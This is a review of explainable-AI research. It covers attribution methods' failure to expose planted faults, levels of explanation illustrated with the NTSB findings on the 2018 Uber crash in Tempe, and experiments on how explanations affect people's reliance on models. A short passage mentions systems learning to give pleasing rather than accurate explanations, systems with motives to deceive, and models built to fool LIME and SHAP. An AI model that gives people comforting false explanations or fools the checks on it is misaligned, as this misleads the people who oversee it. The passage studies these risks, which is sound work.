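The methods did best at identifying the background. The classifier had learned to use it, since it could sort pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The team scored each map for its visual similarity to a map of the background, where 1 means identical. All fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, but two scored below 0.1 on a stricter comparison.

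To test for wrong labels, the team compared maps of the same image from a network trained with the right label and one trained with the wrong label. A useful method would give different maps, but their similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. In a more basic failure, Guided Backpropagation and several related methods produced almost the same map after the team wiped the network's upper layers, so an engineer could see a sensible map even though the model was broken.

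The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The model with wrong labels got a median rating of 1 or 2, depending on the attribution method, but most participants rejected it because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 across the methods. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. The team cautions that dog breeds may be too easy a subject, because people can often judge the predictions themselves, which they could not do with X-rays unless they had medical training.

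### Faults that nobody suspects

An engineer usually does not know in advance which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three signals to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they calculated

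score = P(network predicts class j once the signal is added | it did not predict j before)

where j is the class that carried the signal in training. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

They then tested feature attribution and two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as "tag". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew about them and tested for them, but both struggled with the blur. When the researchers looked only at images without the signal, as an unsuspecting engineer would, none of the three reliably exposed the faulty network. Attribution also gave false positives, because the maps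 tended to highlight the tag even for normal networks that ignored it.

In an experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers. Those who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Among people who had not been warned about possible spurious signals, each of the three types of explanation lowered the median to 3, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, concept activation lowered the median to 2, and the other two types left it at 3.

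Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the measures used in the first part of this study are hard to interpret. In a simple test of the measure for known signals, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while perfect heat maps scored 1. They proposed training a classifier to judge from an explanation alone whether the network it explains is faulty. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks and kept 30 of each for the final test. On simple pictures of shapes, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images.

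So the explanations did contain evidence of the fault, often in a form that people cannot see. This corrects the earlier study but offers limited help to an engineer, because the classifier had been trained on many networks with the fault it was meant to detect. An engineer who has one model and doesn't suspect a fault has no such examples. Unsuspected faults are easier to find in readable models, as the asthma rule showed.

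Even data scientists often trust interpretability tools too much and misuse them, according to Kareem and colleagues' summary of *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study by Kaur, Caruana and colleagues. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) reports a survey in which participants had trouble using popular explanation tools to find planted faults, even in fairly simple examples. Many participants were inexperienced, and the tools were not specifically designed for debugging. More experienced participants' answers suggested that explanations may mainly help people confirm what they already suspect.

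### Explanations as diagnostic tests

Confirming a suspicion can still be valuable if people know which suspicions a method can confirm. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compare IML methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's health as a whole. They argue that researchers should stop offering IML as a general solution to "trust" or "debugging" and establish which problems each method detects.

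Their procedure has three steps, which they illustrate with a model that detects objects in photographs:

1. Define the problem narrowly. "Debug the model" is too vague. The developer suspects that the model reports a tennis racket whenever it sees a person, so the question is whether it relies on an object that often appears alongside the target.
2. Choose a method that measures the right thing, after checking that simpler tools, such as the model's own confidence scores, are not enough. Reading SHAP values as the effects of small changes in the inputs would fail this step.
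3. Test the method twice. The first test is whether it is faithful to the model. The second is whether it helps people find the problem, which the developer can check by planting the fault in some models and asking data scientists to pick them out.

Researchers skip the second test most often. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* examined explainability papers from machine learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a study with users.

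By this standard, the experiments with planted faults are a start. They support using attribution maps to check for a visible shortcut that the engineer already suspects, and they give good reason not to use the maps to search for wrong labels. Chen and colleagues accordingly call existing methods *potential* diagnostics. But each test in their approach covers only one narrow problem, which somebody has to think of first. A test for metal tokens, for example, would have missed the inverted colours at Mount Sinai.

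Calling IML a debugging tool can be a recommendation, because debugging is a specific task and success at it can be measured. Patients benefit if an engineer discovers that a network relies on a hospital's markings before it reaches a clinic. Dazeley and colleagues, however, use the comparison to point out a limit, because they are concerned with the person affected by a decision. A patient who asks why the network flagged her X-ray can't learn the reason from the heat maps that an engineer checked before its release.

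## A fatal self-driving car crash and the levels of explanation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Dazeley and colleagues, who misdate the crash to 2017, use it as the running example in their case against relying on interpretable machine learning (IML) alone. They argue that a self-driving system should be able to explain its decisions to its user, insurers, the authorities and the public, so that nobody has to wait for experts to go through its log files.

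They imagine four explanations that the car might give:

- The system did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle.
- It was motivated to stay in the right lane because its exit was approaching.
- It believed that the person was giving way.
- It believed that it had the right of way and that the person would expect it to continue.

A real explanation might combine several of these, or it might be something more ordinary, such as a mechanical failure or a wrong setting. Dazeley and colleagues use each of the four to illustrate a different level of explanation, not to identify the actual cause. They argue that IML provides only the lowest level.

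### The five levels

The levels come from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, which grades explanations of behaviour by how much intention they assume. Dazeley and colleagues adapt this scale to decision-making AI systems, which they call agents.

| Level | What the explanation describes | Illustration | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | The agent's reaction to the inputs it has just received | A vervet monkey automatically raises the alarm when it sees a snake | What objects did you observe? |
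| Disposition (first-order) | The goals, beliefs or memories that moved the agent to act | A monkey heads for a patch of bright colour because it wants sweet fruit | Why did you want to be in that lane? |
| Social (second-order) | The agent's beliefs about its own or others' states of mind | A monkey in a zoo sees the keeper with a bucket and concludes that the keeper intends to feed it | Why did you slow down when the pedestrian approached? |
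| Cultural (Nth-order) | What the agent has worked out that others expect of it | Two people walking towards each other both step to the left, each expecting the other to do so | Why didn't you slow down for the pedestrian? |
| Reflective (meta) | How the system produced or chose its explanation | A program lists the rules that led to its answer | How did you conclude that the person was giving way? |

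The cultural level is called "Nth-order" because expectations can be nested without limit. A car might predict what a pedestrian will do, then what the pedestrian expects the car to do, and so on. The reflective level is separate from the scale from ethology and applies to all four other levels, since a person can ask how the system arrived at any of its explanations.

An explanation can mention other people and still be reactive. Suppose a car has a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk, and a heat map shows which parts of the camera image led to a prediction. Dazeley and colleagues count this as reactive because it relates one model's output to its inputs. A social explanation would also have to describe how the prediction changed the car's driving, for example that the car slowed because the pedestrian seemed about to cross.

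### Why IML is not enough on its own

The argument starts from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller divides explaining into two processes. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. In the social process, they convey these to another person.

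According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which Miller calls the foil, even if they don't state it. Explanations are also selected, because people expect to hear one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. And they are social, because a speaker adapts them to what the listener already seems to believe. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles and other small creatures. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, it only has to mention the six legs, although a full account of the classification would also include the wings and eyes. In Miller's view, much of the work in explainable AI only presents a chain of causes, which is not yet an explanation.

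Dazeley and colleagues build on this in four steps:

1. An explanation has to fit what a particular person wants to know, so producing one is a social process as well as a cognitive one.
2. IML describes how an agent reacted to one set of inputs. It was mostly designed by and for experts, and there is little evidence that it makes the public trust or understand AI systems.
3. People who share a road or a home with an agent also need to know what it was trying to do, what it expected others to do, and what it thought they expected of it.
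4. IML is therefore insufficient as a complete approach to XAI.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is based on psychology rather than on tests of AI systems. Dazeley and colleagues present a conceptual model and leave its implementation to others. Experiments would be needed to show whether people benefit from the higher levels.

Dazeley and colleagues consider IML necessary but not enough on its own, since the reactive explanations it provides are the foundation for all the others. For example, a car can't explain that it thought a pedestrian was giving way unless it can also report that it detected the pedestrian.

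Broad-XAI would combine the levels in a conversation with three repeating stages. The system first interprets the question, using a model of what the listener already knows. It then checks the question for false assumptions. Finally, it answers at the highest relevant level it has not yet used. If the listener asks a more detailed question or looks confused, the system goes down a level. Dazeley and colleagues prefer this to giving all the levels at once, which would overwhelm the listener with causes that may be irrelevant.

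### What the investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
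| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the left lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

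Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing. It relied instead on a typical goal for each type of object, assuming, for example, that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

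The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was not allowed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. Stopping from 43 miles per hour (19.3 metres per second) at that rate takes at least 19.3² / (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, and the car had only about 22 metres left. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the human operator take over, but it gave the operator no warning during that second. After that second, the software still could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

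Two other safeguards failed. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

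### Comparing the imagined explanations with the findings

The reactive explanation is true but incomplete. The system detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise it as a person pushing a bicycle. The explanation would be useful if it included that the system kept changing its classification of the object and erased the object's history each time.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car failed to avoid Herzberg because of a disposition to keep its lane. That explanation has some basis, because the car was in the right lane and its route included a right turn at the next junction. But 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object.

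The social explanation is false. The software could not have believed that a person was giving way, because it had not identified a person. Its prediction that a vehicle or a cyclist would continue along the next lane helps to explain why it did not slow down earlier. But the "goal" behind that prediction was a default for a type of object, which is a very minimal belief about someone's intentions.

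The cultural explanation is the most troubling of the four. Arizona law requires pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, although drivers must take care to avoid hitting them. An explanation from the car based on its right of way would have sounded reasonable and suited Uber. But the NTSB describes no reasoning about right of way in the software.

Dazeley and colleagues use almost this answer to show how a conversation might begin. Someone asks why the car didn't give way to the pedestrian, and the car replies that it had the right of way and believed the pedestrian would expect it to continue. They admire this reply because it implies that the car had perceived the pedestrian. In Tempe, that implication would have been false. Their procedure guards against this, since the system should check the assumptions in a question before it answers. If the car had not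 detected a pedestrian, it should go straight to a reactive explanation, so the procedure, followed properly, would have given an answer at the level of IML.

### Who explains the company's decisions?

Dazeley and colleagues mention in a footnote that emergency braking was not enabled, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings. None of their four explanations covers this, and it is not clear that any of their levels could.

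The disposition level comes closest. Dazeley and colleagues say that it should cover any safety rule the agent is following, so the car could have explained that it held off braking for a second to check for a false alarm. But this doesn't explain why Uber adopted the rule. According to the NTSB, Uber worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB names the company's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing causes.

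An explanation generated by the car would probably contain none of this. The investigators needed the car's logs, but they also used interviews, video, records from a streaming service, company policies and Volvo's simulations.

Miller's account of explanation better accommodates a company's choices. It includes Aristotle's "final" cause, the purpose something serves, which Miller applies to the reason an algorithm was implemented at all. It also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between asking how something came about and asking what it is for. Ball bearings, unlike planets, are round because somebody designed them that way. The one-second delay was also designed, and only its designers can say what it was for.

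Miller's idea of a foil also helps to sort the causes of the crash. If someone asks why the car hit Herzberg when an ordinary Volvo of the same model would probably have stopped or slowed sharply, the answer is that the factory braking was off. If they ask why the operator didn't stop the car, the answer is that she was looking at her phone. If they ask why the software didn't predict that Herzberg would cross, the answer is that it kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for jaywalking. All three answers are true, but only the last is about how the software interpreted its inputs.

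The explanation of Uber's design choices was also the most useful for preventing another crash. Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its classification changes, allows for jaywalking and no longer delays emergency braking. Uber also left Volvo's braking system switched on. Engineers could make these changes without deciding whether the car had beliefs. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

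Companies can also explain such choices before anything goes wrong. US policy at the time invited, but did not require, developers of self-driving cars to publish an assessment of their own safety. Uber published its assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. In a letter (NHTSA, 2020), the federal road safety regulator responds to the NTSB's recommendation to make such assessments compulsory.

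### Models that have no motives

Dazeley and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to the critique. Decision trees, random forests, regressions and image classifiers have no motives beyond their programmed task of making a prediction, so seeking a disposition explanation for one would be "relatively meaningless". Such an explanation also adds little for an agent that pursues a single goal chosen by an engineer.

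The higher levels therefore don't apply to most of the models discussed so far. The pneumonia model, the Florida rule lists and the lenders' credit models make predictions and have no goals of their own. An applicant who asks why a checking account should count against them is asking about the lender's goals. A disposition explanation from the credit model would have to include an invented motive, because the model is only a formula.

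The applicant lacks a justification, so Dazeley and colleagues are right that a SHAP chart leaves an important question unanswered. For a credit score, though, the answer has to come from the lender rather than from a higher level of the model.

### Explanations that people like to hear

An explanation that mentions an agent's goals can be convincing for the wrong reasons, even when the agent does have goals. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) cites evidence that people can treat artificial systems as if they had intentions. Adults sometimes even accept purposes as explanations of inanimate processes, for example when they are short of time. The paper therefore suggests that purpose-based explanations might work particularly well for self-driving cars. That supports the disposition level, but people who readily accept purposes may also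 accept made-up ones.

Dazeley and colleagues describe three ways in which an understandable explanation can mislead:

- A system that learns from people's reactions may learn to give the explanations that satisfy them instead of the accurate ones.
- A system may have a reason to deceive, for instance if it negotiates with customers on a company's behalf.
- A simplified explanation may leave out something important.

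Broad-XAI is exposed to the first danger. The conversation ends at what Dazeley and colleagues call quiescence, when the listener has understood and accepted the decision and has no more questions. But people can also stop asking because an explanation is comforting. Someone who heard that the car had the right of way might well have stopped there. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win people's trust or get them to act in a positive way.

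The reflective level is meant to protect against this. Dazeley and colleagues would keep it separate from the agent's learning, memory and rewards, so that the agent could not learn to make this level's explanations more pleasing. They accept that these explanations may be harder to understand, and describe them as based on IML. In their scheme, IML is therefore both the foundation for the higher levels and a way to check whether the explanations from those levels are true.

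The check is only as reliable as the method behind it. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a model that fools both LIME and SHAP, so a reflective explanation that relied on either could also mislead. A component that people can read directly would be safer, which favours Rudin's approach. Dazeley and colleagues also expect that organisations with something to hide will refuse to provide reflective explanations, and they leave it to governments to compel these organisations to do so.

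### Explaining agents that learn from rewards

The higher levels make more sense for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step *t*, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state sₜ₊₁. Over time, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. A credit model usually scores each applicant separately, but an agent's action affects what it faces next. A record of its states and actions can therefore help explain how it got into a situation, and its rewards give it something like a goal.

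Dazeley and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes the long way round a room to avoid knocking over a vase. Suppose its reward for a route is

reward = −(seconds taken) − 50 × (probability of breaking the vase)

The direct route takes 10 seconds and has a 20% chance of breaking the vase, so its expected reward is −10 − 10 = −20. The long route takes 16 seconds and carries no risk, so its reward is −16, and the robot chooses it. A reactive explanation might be that the vase was the most important object in view. A disposition explanation would also include the robot's goal of avoiding damage. Without that goal, the robot would have chosen the direct route, because its reward would have been −10, compared with −16 for the long route.

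This explanation is exact because the reward has a separate, readable term for each goal. It would be much harder to extract from a neural network that had learned only a single combined score for each route. For an agent like this, a good disposition explanation may depend on the kind of readable design Rudin recommends.

A later proposal, the Causal Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL) Framework, applies the levels to reinforcement learning agents. It adapts a psychologists' diagram of how people explain behaviour. In the framework, an outcome results either from the agent's action or from an event outside its control, such as a wheel slipping. The action results from a goal, and the goal can change with the agent's disposition, for example when the agent passes a safety threshold. The disposition can in turn depend on what others expect of the agent. An explanation can cover the whole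 chain or leave the listener to fill in some of the links. The framework is a plan for research, and nobody has yet implemented all of it.

### What exists so far, and a criticism

Some older systems could already give explanations at some of these levels. Programs designed around explicit beliefs and desires can log them and use the log to explain, for example, that an agent opened a door because it believed someone was outside. They can do this because engineers wrote the beliefs and desires in a readable form. Dazeley and colleagues also describe an extension of LIME that separates an agent's perception from its goals and adapts the explanation to the user. They take this as a sign that Broad-XAI is feasible, although the extension covers only the two lowest levels.

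*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) reports that there are many theoretical models of explanatory dialogue, but that they are hard to implement and only a few tools use them. One simple version lets people customise counterfactual explanations. Large language models have made conversation much easier, though their answers can be fluent without being faithful to the model being explained. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) proposes using them to adapt explanations to people with different levels of knowledge. Its highest level concerns society as a whole, and it lists developers, designers, regulators, owners, users and society as audiences. In the Tempe crash, however, the developers and owners had also made decisions that needed explaining.

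Keenan and Sokol call Broad-XAI complementary to their own work, but they argue that research on XAI overlooks the nature of communication. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they hold that information doesn't simply pass between systems such as law, science and business, because each interprets an event by its own criteria. A court asks whether something was legal, for example, while a scientist asks whether a claim is true. An explanation succeeds if its recipients can accept or reject it with enough confidence for their purposes, even if they don't understand it perfectly.

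This is a fair criticism of a scheme that sorts explanations mainly by what happens inside the agent. An explanation that satisfies a passenger may be useless to an engineer or a judge. Even the NTSB's detailed account serves only some purposes. The agency investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the crash.

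## Experiments on what people gain from explanations

Rudin's argument implies that people do better with a model they can read, and Dazeley and colleagues argue that they need a conversation as well. Experiments can test both ideas, but researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people feel better informed, whether they get better at predicting what the model will do, and whether they make better decisions with its help. People can improve on one of these without improving on the others. For example, a loan officer who can work out a model's score in advance may still fail to notice that the score is wrong.

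### Clear and opaque models of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 Americans priced New York apartments with the help of a model. Like the house-price formula at the start, the model was linear. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model, and the fifth had none. The model used either two or eight features, and it was either clear, with its weights shown on the screen, or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for almost all the apartments. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more, for which they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction,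 and then estimated the sale price themselves.

- **Predicting the model:** People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately.
- **Following the model:** On ordinary apartments, they stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the opaque eight-feature model did. Staying closer would have helped, because participants' own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's.
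- **Noticing mistakes:** The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced both far too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms alone. People with a clear model corrected this inflated price less than people with a black box did.

The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had a known sale price. People without a model estimated that price best, and people with a clear model did worse than people with a black box. The clear eight-feature model, which displayed the most information, also led to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments.

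A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave almost the same results, except for people's confidence in the model. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were more confident that it was right than people with the opaque eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second, there was no significant difference.

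Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The weights on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. People with a clear model had also just worked out its inflated price for the apartment themselves, and that figure may have raised their own estimates.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

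weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first price, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final price. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. This time, the clear model did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

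The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with a clear model again corrected the inflated prices less, but the warning largely eliminated this difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that people will catch a model's errors simply because they can see its formula. They are weaker evidence against Rudin's case for finding faults before a model is used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves chose the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment after another, whereas the Pittsburgh doctors knew their subject and were looking for faults. The experiments also covered only one type of model and one task.

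*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found no significant difference in average error between a readable model (108.75) and a black box (115.90) in an experiment on forecasting demand for bicycles. Control over the forecasts mattered more, with an average error of 128.3 among people who could not change the model's forecasts and 100.0 among those who could use them freely.

### How TalkToModel answers a question

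Unlike a chart, which shows everyone the same information, a conversation lets people ask for what they want to know. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a model. For example, a nurse could ask how a diabetes model's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index rose by 10.

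1. A language model translates the question into a short program built from a fixed set of operations: select the patients over 30, add 10 to their body mass index, and predict.
2. A second component runs these operations on the diabetes model.
3. The system inserts the results into a prewritten sentence.

In this example, the share of patients whom the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The language model does not write the answer, so it can't make up a figure. But if it mistranslates the question, the nurse gets a correct answer to a different question. On test questions about three datasets, the best version produced exactly the right program 64% to 77% of the time.

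If the nurse asks which features mattered most, TalkToModel runs LIME with four different settings and a version of SHAP, then picks the most faithful ranking. To compare them, it adds random noise to the top-ranked features and calculates the average change in the prediction:

(1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here x is the patient's record, εₙ is the noise in the nth of N trials, and m is 1 for the top-ranked features and 0 for the rest, so only the top-ranked features change. The system does this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the results. A high total means the model reacts strongly to the features the ranking puts first. This selects the best available ranking, which may still be poor.

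Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each participant was given five questions to answer with TalkToModel and five with a standard dashboard of charts. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular prediction. With TalkToModel, the healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions, and 92% of their answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 75%, and 66% of their answers were right. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future.

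This is good evidence that conversation helps people find facts about a model, which is closest to the second outcome, predicting the model. The preference ratings measure the first outcome, how people feel. Participants did not have to diagnose a patient or decide whether to accept a prediction.

### A conversational guide for people without AI training

TalkToModel can only answer questions that its operations cover. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained EMCEE to answer any question about an explanation in its own words. EMCEE generated its own training conversations, and a second program removed answers it judged false before the training.

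The researchers recruited 60 people from fields such as business, psychology and biology who had not taken part in research on explainable AI. Participants saw five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with explanations from LIME, SHAP or one of two other attribution methods. Using only the explanations, they had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new photographs. Then 20 people talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general model from which the researchers had built EMCEE, and 20 spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations. Afterwards everyone repeated the test.

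| Group | Right classifier, before | Right classifier, after | Change in self-rated understanding (7-point scale) | Change in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The figures are averages over the four attribution methods. Each combination of group and method had only five participants, so the results for individual methods are uncertain.

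People who talked to EMCEE felt better informed and made better choices. However, Zhang and colleagues had picked photographs for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations, and they acknowledge that explanations do not always reflect how a model works. The test therefore shows that people learned to read the explanations when these pointed to the right choice, but not how they would respond to a misleading one.

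The rise in trust is less clearly a benefit. Three annotators checked a sample of 30 of EMCEE's answers and found about one in six factually wrong. The study did not measure whether participants who trusted the explanations more also accepted more mistakes.

### Loan decisions with a conversational assistant

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on human factors research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Ratings of trust only roughly predict what people will do. In a study of 223 dermatologists cited in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. To detect over-reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, researchers have to give people some wrong advice and see what they do.

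He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) did so in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants decided alone, then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult explanations, which came from five methods including SHAP and counterfactuals:

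- A dashboard let people choose among charts.
- A scripted chat offered a menu of questions.
- A second scripted chat also compared the model's reasons with the three features the participant had named as most important.
- A chat run by GPT-4 accepted any typed question and explained the results in its own words.

| Group | Correct final decisions | Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong |
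|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. When people started with the right answer and the model then gave wrong advice, they kept the right answer 57% of the time without explanations. They kept it only 11% of the time with the GPT-4 chat, significantly less often than with the dashboard.

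Every group would have done better by always taking the advice, which would have given 70%. A lender that cared only about this figure could leave out the human. The usual reason to keep a human is to catch the model's mistakes, and the explanations made people worse at this.

Conversation didn't clearly improve understanding either. The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with the conversational interface, but there was no significant difference in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the scripted chats. Participants found the model more understandable and predictable with either of these than with advice alone. The one objective test compared the three features that participants considered most important with SHAP's ranking, and the GPT-4 group did worst on it. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand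 something more deeply than they do.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but more recent studies have found the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve accuracy. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling which ones to follow. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence still rose.

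By contrast, *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers were 29% more accurate when they had a language model's explanations. But these explanations gave the model's reasoning step by step and may have revealed its answer. In the three-stage experiment, all of the improvement came from seeing the answer.

Surveys of how people feel are therefore weak evidence about their decisions. Truss and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without text from a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. A study of the GPT-4 loan assistant that used only these measures would have missed its weakness against wrong advice.

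### Correcting readings that an explanation does not support

People can also misread an accurate explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied. They then answered four questions, but no single explanation contained the answers to all four.

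The participants mostly understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer they needed, they usually didn't notice and made up a rule for finding it. Four assumed that a feature with a negative SHAP value had to be increased to raise the score. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve, which shows only how the score would respond to a change in that feature.

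Giving people all three explanations on a dashboard did not reliably help. Some took a second explanation as confirmation of their mistake. A chatbot that answered each question with the right type of explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

The Explanation Navigator adds that step. For every question, a language model infers what the user wants to know and checks it against a written description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the current explanation doesn't contain the answer, the system says why and shows one that does. Separate programs calculate the explanations, so the numbers don't come from the language model.

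Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or the curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note. Another had a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and a third had the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions, without a chatbot, about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

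| Share of those six questions answered correctly | SHAP values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
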